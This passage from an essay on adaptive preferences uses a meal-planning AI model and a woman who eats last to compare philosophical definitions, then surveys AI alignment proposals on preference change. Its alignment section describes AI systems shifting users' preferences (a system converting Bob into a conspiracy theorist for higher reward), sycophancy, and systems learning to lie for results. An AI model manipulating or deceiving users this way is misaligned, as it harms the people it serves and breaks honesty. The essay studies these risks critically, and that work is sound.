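The woman may be generous and like to see her husband eat well. She may fear that he will hit her if his portion is too small. Or she may have adapted to a home where women get less, so that a small portion now seems right to her. If we set "husband first" at 0 in every case, the values might be as follows.

| Explanation | Equal shares as things are now | Equal shares in better circumstances |
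|---|---|---|
| Generosity | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Fear | −2.2 | +1, as soon as she is safe |
| Adapted taste | −2.2 | +1, once she has come to want it |

The assistant observes only her choices under current conditions, and all three explanations predict 90 choices in 100. If it started by treating them as equally likely, it should still do so after 10,000 evenings. More evenings would make its estimate of the gap more precise but wouldn't help it identify the cause.

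Studies of women who eat last suggest that all three explanations are realistic. In *How gender norms affect anemia in select villages in rural Odisha, India*, one woman says of her husband and children that "their care is first", and another participant says men eat first because every village gives them more importance. *When women eat last* (Hathi, Coffey and colleagues, 2021) mentions that families may describe the custom as a sign of respect, or as a way for everyone except the cook to eat hot bread.

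Evidence of the role of fear comes from *Complicating narratives of women's food and nutrition insecurity* (Lentz, 2018), which draws on interviews with over 100 women in rural Bangladesh. Earlier research had described husbands who withheld food to control their wives, and others who became violent over how their wives had shared out a meal. Lentz found that women also anticipate violence and often choose to eat less, or worse food, because of it. She calls this "burdened agency" because the women are making decisions, but under threat.

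In *Do changes in women's household status in Nepal improve access to food* (Diamond‐Smith, Puri and colleagues, 2022), newly married women described food as the main way they and their families showed love to each other. Yet the paper concludes that eating last was less a choice than a reflection of relationships and power.

The assistant is most likely to go wrong about the frightened woman. It has recorded a choice between two dinners, but she was choosing between a quiet dinner and a beating. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines what happens when a learner is wrong about which options a person had. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts because it is the only one she noticed, but a robot assumes she also saw a cheaper, larger pack. In the most extreme case, the learner takes her choice for the worst one available and moves towards the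 opposite of what she wants. The assistant makes the same mistake if it concludes that the frightened woman would turn down an equal share in a safe home.

Economists who study travel have a similar problem. According to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, a learned reward can absorb the effects of beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. If the assistant's model leaves out the husband's temper, the assistant will mistake the effect of his temper on the woman's choices for a dislike of fish.

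The assistant could separate what she wants from what she expects to happen if it already knew one of them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes research that inferred what professional tennis players believed about their chances with different serves. The researchers could do this because they could safely assume that every server wanted to win. The assistant can't make a similar assumption about the woman, because it is trying to find out what she wants.

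The ten evenings when she chose equal shares may be more useful than the other ninety. The logistic model treats them as random lapses, but they may have something in common. If her mother was visiting on all ten, perhaps her husband behaves better in front of guests. If all ten came just after payday, she may give up her share only when food is short. Diamond‐Smith and colleagues found that women in households without secure access to food had about eight times the odds of usually or always eating last. An assistant that recorded the date and the amount of food in the house could look for such patterns, although ten evenings are too few to prove much.

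### What each definition requires the assistant to find out

Even if the assistant ruled out fear, it would still need to know whether the woman's preference is defective. That depends on the definition of adaptive preference, and each definition requires information that her dinner choices don't contain.

| Definition | Further question | Evidence that bears on it | Who could supply it | Likely error |
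|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elster | Did an unconscious process turn her against a larger share because she could not have one? | What she used to want, and whether she changed on purpose | Old friends, a sister, partly the woman herself | Missing a woman who never wanted more |
| Colburn | Would the true explanation of her preference still hold if she knew it? | Her reaction to learning the cause | The woman, once someone has found the cause | Passing a woman who knows that she gave up, and why |
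| Bruckner | Would she endorse the preference after considering it and its origin? | Her opinion after thinking it over | The woman, in private | Trusting approval that her upbringing produced |
| Stoljar | Did she form it free of indoctrination and with adequate options? | Her schooling, her income, what happened to women who refused | The woman, relatives, a local women's group | Finding a deficit in nearly every wife |
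| Terlazzo | Did she know of other good ways to live that she could seriously consider? | The marriages and careers she saw when she was young | The woman, people who grew up with her | Suspecting a contented woman in a village with one way of life |
| Enoch | Did injustice towards her shape it, and has she since made it her own? | How her parents treated her and her brothers | The woman, her siblings | Missing a harmful norm that violated nobody's rights |
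| Nussbaum | Does she have a real opportunity to eat enough? | Food in the house, and what happens if she takes more | The woman, a health worker | Mistaking a fast for deprivation |
| Khader | Is she undernourished, did she form the preference in bad conditions, and might she change it? | Her health, her history, her response to discussion | A health worker and the woman | Guessing how the discussion would end |
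| Weimer's preferred version | Is it inconsistent with basic flourishing, and did she lack alternatives she could take seriously? | Her health and the alternatives she considered | A health worker and the woman | Treating an awful alternative as enough |

The woman appears in every row, but she may not be able to speak freely. The interviewers in Diamond‐Smith and colleagues' survey were women who met participants in a private space in their homes, but two of the women they approached could not take part because their families would not allow it. Hathi and colleagues surveyed women by mobile phone and used interviewers of the same sex as the respondent, partly to discourage people from giving the answers they thought were expected. A husband who shares his wife's phone can read whatever she types into a meal planner.

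She may also give the expected answer in private. Hathi and colleagues describe earlier research in which young women in India, but not older ones, reported greater happiness than men despite severe discrimination. The earlier researchers suggested that young women may perform happiness because people expect it of them. This matters most for Bruckner's criterion, because an assistant that uses it relies almost entirely on what she says about her own preference.

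Another source of evidence is what women do when their circumstances change. In Diamond‐Smith and colleagues' study of 200 newly married women, those who started working outside the home had about half the odds of usually or always eating last, though their diets were no more varied. They may have eaten last less often because they had more power at home or because they no longer thought they should eat last, but the study doesn't show which.

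*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a proof that someone's rewards can be worked out, up to a constant, from her behaviour in two sufficiently different environments. This supports observing people in more than one setting, which is also the idea behind testing a preference by offering more options. But the method works only if the person wants the same things in both environments, and if her preference is adaptive, what she wants may change with the environment.

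### How the definition can decide the plan

Suppose the assistant has gathered what evidence it can and has to choose a default. Let p be the probability that the woman's preference is defective. If it is not defective, the assistant relies on its estimate from her choices, and equal shares is worth −2.2 to her. If it is defective, suppose that equal shares is worth +1, since she would be better fed. The expected value of equal shares is then:

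−2.2(1 − p) + p

This is zero when p is about 0.69. Equal shares is the better default when p is higher, and the assistant should leave her usual plan alone when p is lower.

Under a simple threshold test, her preference is defective if it leaves her below a minimum level of nutrition. This is cruder than Nussbaum's test, which concerns whether she *could* eat enough and leaves the choice to her. A health worker has found that she is anaemic, so the assistant puts p at 0.95. Equal shares then has an expected value of −0.11 + 0.95, or +0.84, and the assistant changes the plan.

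Under Khader's definition, the woman's preference is adaptive only if it meets three conditions. The assistant is again 95 per cent sure that the preference is inconsistent with basic flourishing. If it is, the assistant is 90 per cent sure that she formed it under bad conditions. If both are true, the assistant thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she could be persuaded to change it. Multiplying these gives p = 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 0.51. Equal shares now has an expected value of about −0.56, so the assistant keeps husband first.

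The woman has made the same 100 choices and has the same anaemia in both calculations. The result depends mainly on the probability that she could be persuaded, which is the hardest of the three to estimate.

| Probability that she could be persuaded | p | Expected value of equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.51 | −0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | −0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | +0.26 |
| 1 | 0.86 | +0.54 |

Equal shares becomes the better plan once this probability exceeds about 0.80. On Khader's 2011 wording, it is enough that the woman *might* change her mind, so the probability is close to 1 and equal shares is clearly better. The figure of 0.6 fits the "would" of her later article better. A developer programming the definition would have to choose between these readings, and the choice could reverse the plan.

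The two tests differ mostly over women who are malnourished, formed their preference in bad conditions, and would still give their food away after thinking it over in better ones. The assistant estimates a 34 per cent chance that the user is such a woman. If she is, equal shares count as a gain of 1 for her under the threshold test and a loss of 2.2 under Khader's definition. Weimer thinks Khader cannot exempt this kind of preference without appealing to autonomy.

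### Numbers that the choices do not supply

The calculation adds 2.2 to 1 as if they measured the same thing, but 2.2 describes how consistently the woman chooses, while 1 is a guess at how much better off she would be with more food. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) shows why the first number has no natural unit. If we multiply a person's values and the randomness in her choices by the same amount, the model predicts the same choices. Suppose the assistant sets the rationality parameter to 2 instead of 1, which assumes her choices are less random. The gap that explains her 90 choices then falls to 1.1. With p at 0.51, the expected value of equal shares rises from −0.56 to about −0.02, which is almost a tie.

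The +1 is just as uncertain. If eating enough were worth 3 to her, equal shares would score about 0.47 higher at p = 0.51, on the original scale. Anaemia can be serious, so 3 may be the better guess, but the assistant can't learn from her choices whether it is.

Equal shares may not help the woman even when her preference is defective. If she believes that she deserves less food and her husband is also violent, her preference may be defective on Khader's definition, but equal shares would still put her in danger tonight. If she acts only from fear, her preference is not defective, and −2.2 is a fair estimate of how equal shares would affect her now, because her choices already reflect the beating she expects. The assistant would then be right not to change the plan, but it would be a mistake to record that she wants less food.

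### Discounting, replacing and asking

Discounting a preference means giving it less weight, or none, as evidence of what is good for the person who holds it. Discounting alone cannot make equal shares the better plan. If the assistant gives the woman's choices half their normal weight, the gap in favor of husband first shrinks from 2.2 to 1.1. At a tenth of the weight, the gap is 0.22. If the assistant ignores her choices altogether, the plans are tied and the assistant has no reason to prefer either.

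Equal shares scored highest in the earlier calculation only because the assistant replaced the discounted preference with a +1 for better nutrition. That value comes from a view about what is good for people. A threshold test provides such a view, because anyone who thinks malnutrition makes a woman's preference defective already thinks food is good for her. An assistant that took its replacement values from Nussbaum's list would sometimes go against its users' wishes.

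A procedural definition can give the assistant a reason to remove a preference, but no way to work out what should replace it. Suppose the assistant is 90 per cent sure that the woman's preference meets Enoch's condition of having been shaped by injustice. It then has good reason to doubt that the preference is fully hers, but it doesn't know what she would otherwise have wanted. Without the injustice she might have wanted half the fish, or she might have been generous and given most of it away. The assistant could use the average preference of other women in her district, but they may have grown up with the same norms. Enoch could accept this limitation, since he does not treat a deficit in autonomy as a reason to interfere.

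Asking differs from both because it gives the assistant new evidence before it changes anything. Suppose the assistant could learn for certain whether the woman's preference is defective, and would switch to equal shares only if it was. On Khader's figures, the expected value of asking would be +0.51, compared with 0 for keeping her usual plan and −0.56 for changing it without asking. If the assistant judged correctly from her answers only 80 per cent of the time, the expected value would still be about +0.20. If it judged correctly less than about 68 per cent of the time, asking would no longer be useful, and it should keep her usual plan.

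This makes the conversation look like a test that she either passes or fails, which is not what Khader has in mind. The assistant is considering only two plans, and the best one may not be among them. The woman might be happy to serve her husband first and still want to keep back an egg for herself, or to cook more lentils. Under Khader's approach, the assistant should raise the subject before it corrects anything. It could mention that her portions look low in iron and ask whether she would like ideas. Its estimate of 0.6 is a guess about how such a conversation would go, so it makes little sense to rely on that guess when the assistant could talk to her.

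Knowing why someone made a choice also helps predict her later choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept because it records that someone ranks one option above another but not why. They argue that without the reasons, we are unlikely to predict what she would endorse in a new situation. During a month at her sister's home, the woman may give her sister her fish if she eats last out of generosity, but eat it herself if she eats last out of fear.

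Silent correction has drawbacks that the expected values leave out. If the assistant quietly makes equal shares the default, the woman may find out at the table, with her husband watching. She may move her fish onto his plate, and the assistant will then record equal shares as a success. Quietly planning husband-first meals every night also has drawbacks. She may never find out that she is short of iron, and the assistant may help preserve the habit, a danger that *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) discusses as "reward lock-in".

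Asking can also do harm. *Perinatal mental health and its social determinants*, a study from rural Telangana in India, found that women around the time of childbirth often lacked the power to decide what they ate, yet others shamed them for not eating well if something went wrong with the birth. A message telling the woman to eat more could feel like another accusation. The assistant should ask without blaming her, let her drop the subject, and keep her answers where her husband cannot read them. If she says she is afraid of him, the assistant should offer to put her in touch with people who can protect her instead of giving her a new meal plan.

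## What AI alignment proposals say about preferences that should not count

The meal-planning assistant had to choose a definition because different definitions led it to plan different dinners. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act in accordance with people's values, face the same choice when they decide which of a user's preferences a system should serve. They also worry that the AI system itself may change what people want, a cause that Elster and Nussbaum did not consider. Sorting their proposals into procedural and substantive tests is a matter of interpretation, because the proposals are not definitions of adaptive preference.

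### Preferences that an AI system can change

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues modelled a person who moves between "cognitive states" and judges the same actions differently in each. In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob rates seeing them at −100 and being left alone at 10. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates seeing more at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings at each moment over three steps, showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone scores 30. The system therefore does best by converting him, although he did not want it to.

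The same ratings fit the case of Diana, who is lying tired on the sofa and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but is glad of the nudges once she is up and energised. Many people who object to what happens to Bob would approve of nudging Diana. A formula that uses only the ratings must treat the two cases alike, so Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right answer may depend on facts the model leaves out. Procedural tests add facts about how the person changed, and substantive tests add facts about what she now wants.

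They compare eight notions of what it would mean for a system to be aligned with someone whose preferences change:

| Notion | Whose evaluations count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Encourages the system to make people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything before | Gives the system a free hand to change her |
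| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system must not affect how they develop | May allow little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Still allows some influence, such as clickbait |
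| Privileged reward | A single evaluation chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Those of every state she could reach | May allow nothing except doing nothing |

Three of these resemble a test of reflective endorsement. Under final reward, the person looks back on what happened and judges it. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly hold that a nudge is legitimate if people later judge that it left them better off. Pettigrew replied that this test can mislead when the nudge has manipulated the person, and suggested requiring approval both before and after the nudge. Bob, for example, would approve of his conversion once it was complete.

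ParetoUD extends Pettigrew's suggestion. The system may do something only if, in every state the person could reach, they would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. This protects Bob but also prevents Diana's trainer from ever nudging her. If the woman who eats last has adapted to deprivation, she now rates equal shares below her usual plan, so the assistant could not switch plans however glad she would later be.

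Privileged reward covers proposals such as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", under which an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Like Bruckner, Yudkowsky appeals to what people would approve of on reflection, but he assumes far more knowledge than Bruckner thought reasonable to require. Privileged reward does not have to involve endorsement, because a developer could equally choose an evaluation based on Nussbaum's list.

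The resemblance is also limited because people in the model rate the system's actions, not changes in themselves. They cannot directly report that they now like something but disapprove of how they came to like it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest extending the model.

A bigger gap for dealing with adaptive preferences is that they measure influence against how the person would have changed if the system had done nothing. If a girl's family teaches her to expect less than her brothers, that counts as her natural development. They grant that natural development may not be good, but apart from privileged reward, none of the eight notions gives a reason to discount what she learned. Their invented examples show that each notion can fail, but not how often it would.

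### When better information is not enough

Another approach is to serve a person's informed preferences, which Nussbaum thought were not enough on their own. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this as a partial solution that works when someone's preferences change because she has learned something.

But they argue that it does not settle cases of genuine value change, in which a person's values change without her becoming better informed. Citing Sen and Nussbaum, they include among these cases people who adapt to oppressive or addictive environments. For example, a woman who has come to value self-denial may know every fact about nutrition. A system that serves her current preferences is still free to shift them, and combining the preferences she has had at different times requires deciding how much weight each deserves.

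Zhi-Xuan and colleagues turn to the ideal of a good assistant rather than a list of capabilities like Nussbaum's. Such an assistant doesn't assume that it knows what a person wants or pretend that a hard choice is easy. It recognises that her values can take priority over her immediate requests, and lets those values change in "normatively acceptable" ways without manipulating her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to work out the details by agreement.

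This standard applies to the assistant's behavior, so as it stands it does not test the user's preferences, either procedurally or substantively. To apply it, someone would still have to say which changes are "normatively acceptable". The husbands in the woman's village, for example, might agree that a good assistant never comments on who eats the fish.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that judgements about harmful AI outputs should give priority to the people most affected by the harm, partly because those people tend to know more about it. Adaptation weakens that reason, since the people most affected may complain least, like the widows in the 1944 survey that Sen used.

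### Richer accounts of what people value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) want both AI systems and the institutions around them to serve what people value. Like Zhi-Xuan and colleagues elsewhere, they think preferences leave out too much for this, since someone who puts her career before her relationships looks the same whether she is ambitious or has given in to pressure. They propose "thick models of value", which would record what a value means to people and how it relates to other values.

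Some AI alignment proposals use one test to decide what counts as a value and another to decide whether a change in values is legitimate. The first is meant to separate values from addictions, passing fads and, on one version, mere means to an end such as getting rich. Under the second, a change is legitimate if the person has reconsidered what is important and would endorse the change on further reflection, but not if it results from outside pressure or manipulation.

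The test of change is procedural. It combines Bruckner's idea of endorsement with something like the requirement that reflection be independent. The test of what counts as a value is partly substantive, since one version admits only standards that are part of living well. Edelman and colleagues compare this test to a grammar, which limits the form of what people say but leaves the content to them. A wife's ideal of self-denial could therefore pass it, because the ideal is not a fad and she may not hold it as a means to anything else. The test of change gives conflicting results if she endorses the ideal after a great deal of reflection, because her upbringing was still a kind of outside pressure.

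Edelman and colleagues illustrate their approach with Moral Graph Elicitation, a method that Klingefjord and colleagues developed. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in deciding. Some people who began by wanting the chatbot to quote the Bible against abortion ended up caring about whether the girl could talk to mentors she trusted. Participants then judge whether a person in that situation would become wiser by following one value instead of another, and these judgements determine which values rank highest.

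In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is encouraging evidence that people with opposed opinions can accept a common procedure, but it doesn't show that the procedure detects adaptive preferences. If everyone in a village thinks it wise for a wife to eat last, the procedure will rank that value near the top.

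Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who work at universities and at AI companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, put more weight on what is good for people. In *Positive Alignment*, they argue that AI systems should support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They note that users may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to real understanding. Their idea of flourishing draws on theories that emphasise happiness, satisfied desires, objective goods or virtue, and they expect these to reinforce one another. The theories may conflict in the case of the woman who eats last, since she may be happy and have what she wants but not have enough food.

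Laukkonen and colleagues let users and communities decide what flourishing means for them. They approve of a system that helps a user align her actions with her higher-order goals if she has authorised it to, but reject one that sets those goals for her. They would also let people choose a system that simply follows instructions.

The aim is therefore substantive, but the system needs the user's permission to act against her immediate wishes. This requirement protects her better from the developer than from the effects of her upbringing. The wife in Friedman's example, who wants to stop minding the dishes, could authorise an assistant to make her more obedient, and it would be serving her higher-order goal. If it refused because obedience is bad for her, it would be relying on its own view of flourishing. The proposal is also at an early stage, and Laukkonen and colleagues say that benchmarks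 for positive outcomes are only beginning to emerge.

### A floor under everyone's preferences

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should not follow people's combined preferences when these fall below a fixed minimum standard. The standard is competence within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Systems can adapt to widely differing values that meet this standard, but a preference that falls below it doesn't count even if most people share it. For example, an assistant should not help someone pay a bribe, even where bribery is normal. Developers would check their systems against outside standards, such as forecast accuracy, instead of relying on users' approval.

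Like Nussbaum's test, this one depends on what a preference is for, but it does not depend on whether the user has enough to eat. Kazeev and Phan measure competence by the user's own goal. If the woman wants above all to keep her husband content, a competent meal planner might go on giving him most of the fish. The floor does help her in another way, since an honest assistant could not tell her that she was eating enough just because she wanted to hear it.

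Kazeev and Phan's strongest evidence concerns sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users because people reward agreement. It supports the view that approval is a poor guide to truth, but it is weaker evidence about whether people want things that are bad for them. Kazeev and Phan also defend the floor by saying that it reflects what people want from AI when they think about it, so their content-based test depends partly on what people endorse.

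Kazeev and Phan also warn that any system designed to do people good will learn to lie to them if it optimizes only for results. For example, exaggerating how well a treatment works may persuade patients to keep taking it. They therefore make honesty a limit that no benefit can override. Under this limit, the meal planner could not tell the woman that a doctor had ordered equal shares, even if the lie would get her to eat properly.

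### Do developers impose their values?

The main objection to a substantive test in an AI system is that it lets developers impose their values on users. Laukkonen and colleagues say that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month. They accept that a system designed to promote flourishing could push users towards a narrow set of values and present this as kindness. Terlazzo's complaint about disrespect seems stronger here than against Nussbaum's list, because a user may not know that an assistant has discounted her preference.

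The usual reply is that a preference learner without such a test also depends on value judgments. Edelman and colleagues point out that a researcher could ask about infinitely many comparisons, so choosing the questions requires a view about what matters. Economists who set aside choices made under addiction likewise need a standard for which choices are distorted, and they cannot get it from the choices themselves. Laukkonen and colleagues find value judgments in ordinary safety training too. Hardly anyone objects when a model refuses to help build a bomb, but the same model may help make a factory farm more efficient, which is also a moral matter. The meal planner's offer of only two plans already reflected a value judgment, and treating her ninety choices as a record of her interests would favor the custom that helped produce them.

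Although the reply shows that no design is neutral, some designs are more open to the objection than others. If an assistant follows the woman's choices, she can correct it by choosing differently, but an assistant that discounts them may treat her protest as another adaptive preference. A developer who uses a substantive test therefore has more to justify. Telling users what the test is and letting them challenge the result would help, and Edelman and colleagues want systems to represent values in a form that people can inspect and contest. These measures are less useful to a woman whose husband controls the phone, since he may be the one who changes the settings.

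Letting the people affected negotiate the standards would take some power away from developers. Kazeev and Phan object that if the participants hold bad values, the process may endorse them. That is a serious worry about negotiated standards, but it applies to companies as well, because developers choose which outside standards to use and how strictly to enforce them. Kazeev and Phan themselves allow some compromise on strictness so that people will use the product.

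### Evidence from people with few options

None of these proposals appears to have been tested among people living in deprivation. A representative sample of Americans will include some poor people, but the 89 per cent figure measures whether participants thought the process was fair, and someone who has learned to expect little may think almost any process fair.

A more useful study would compare what a system infers about people's preferences before their circumstances improve with what they want afterwards. In Nussbaum's example of a village near Mahabubnagar, a system that learned only from the women's early complaints would have given clean water a low priority. A good test for adaptation should have cast doubt on that conclusion before the government programme arrived. The study would also need to include preferences that last when people's options improve, such as some women's preference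 for the veil, to check whether the test wrongly discounts them.
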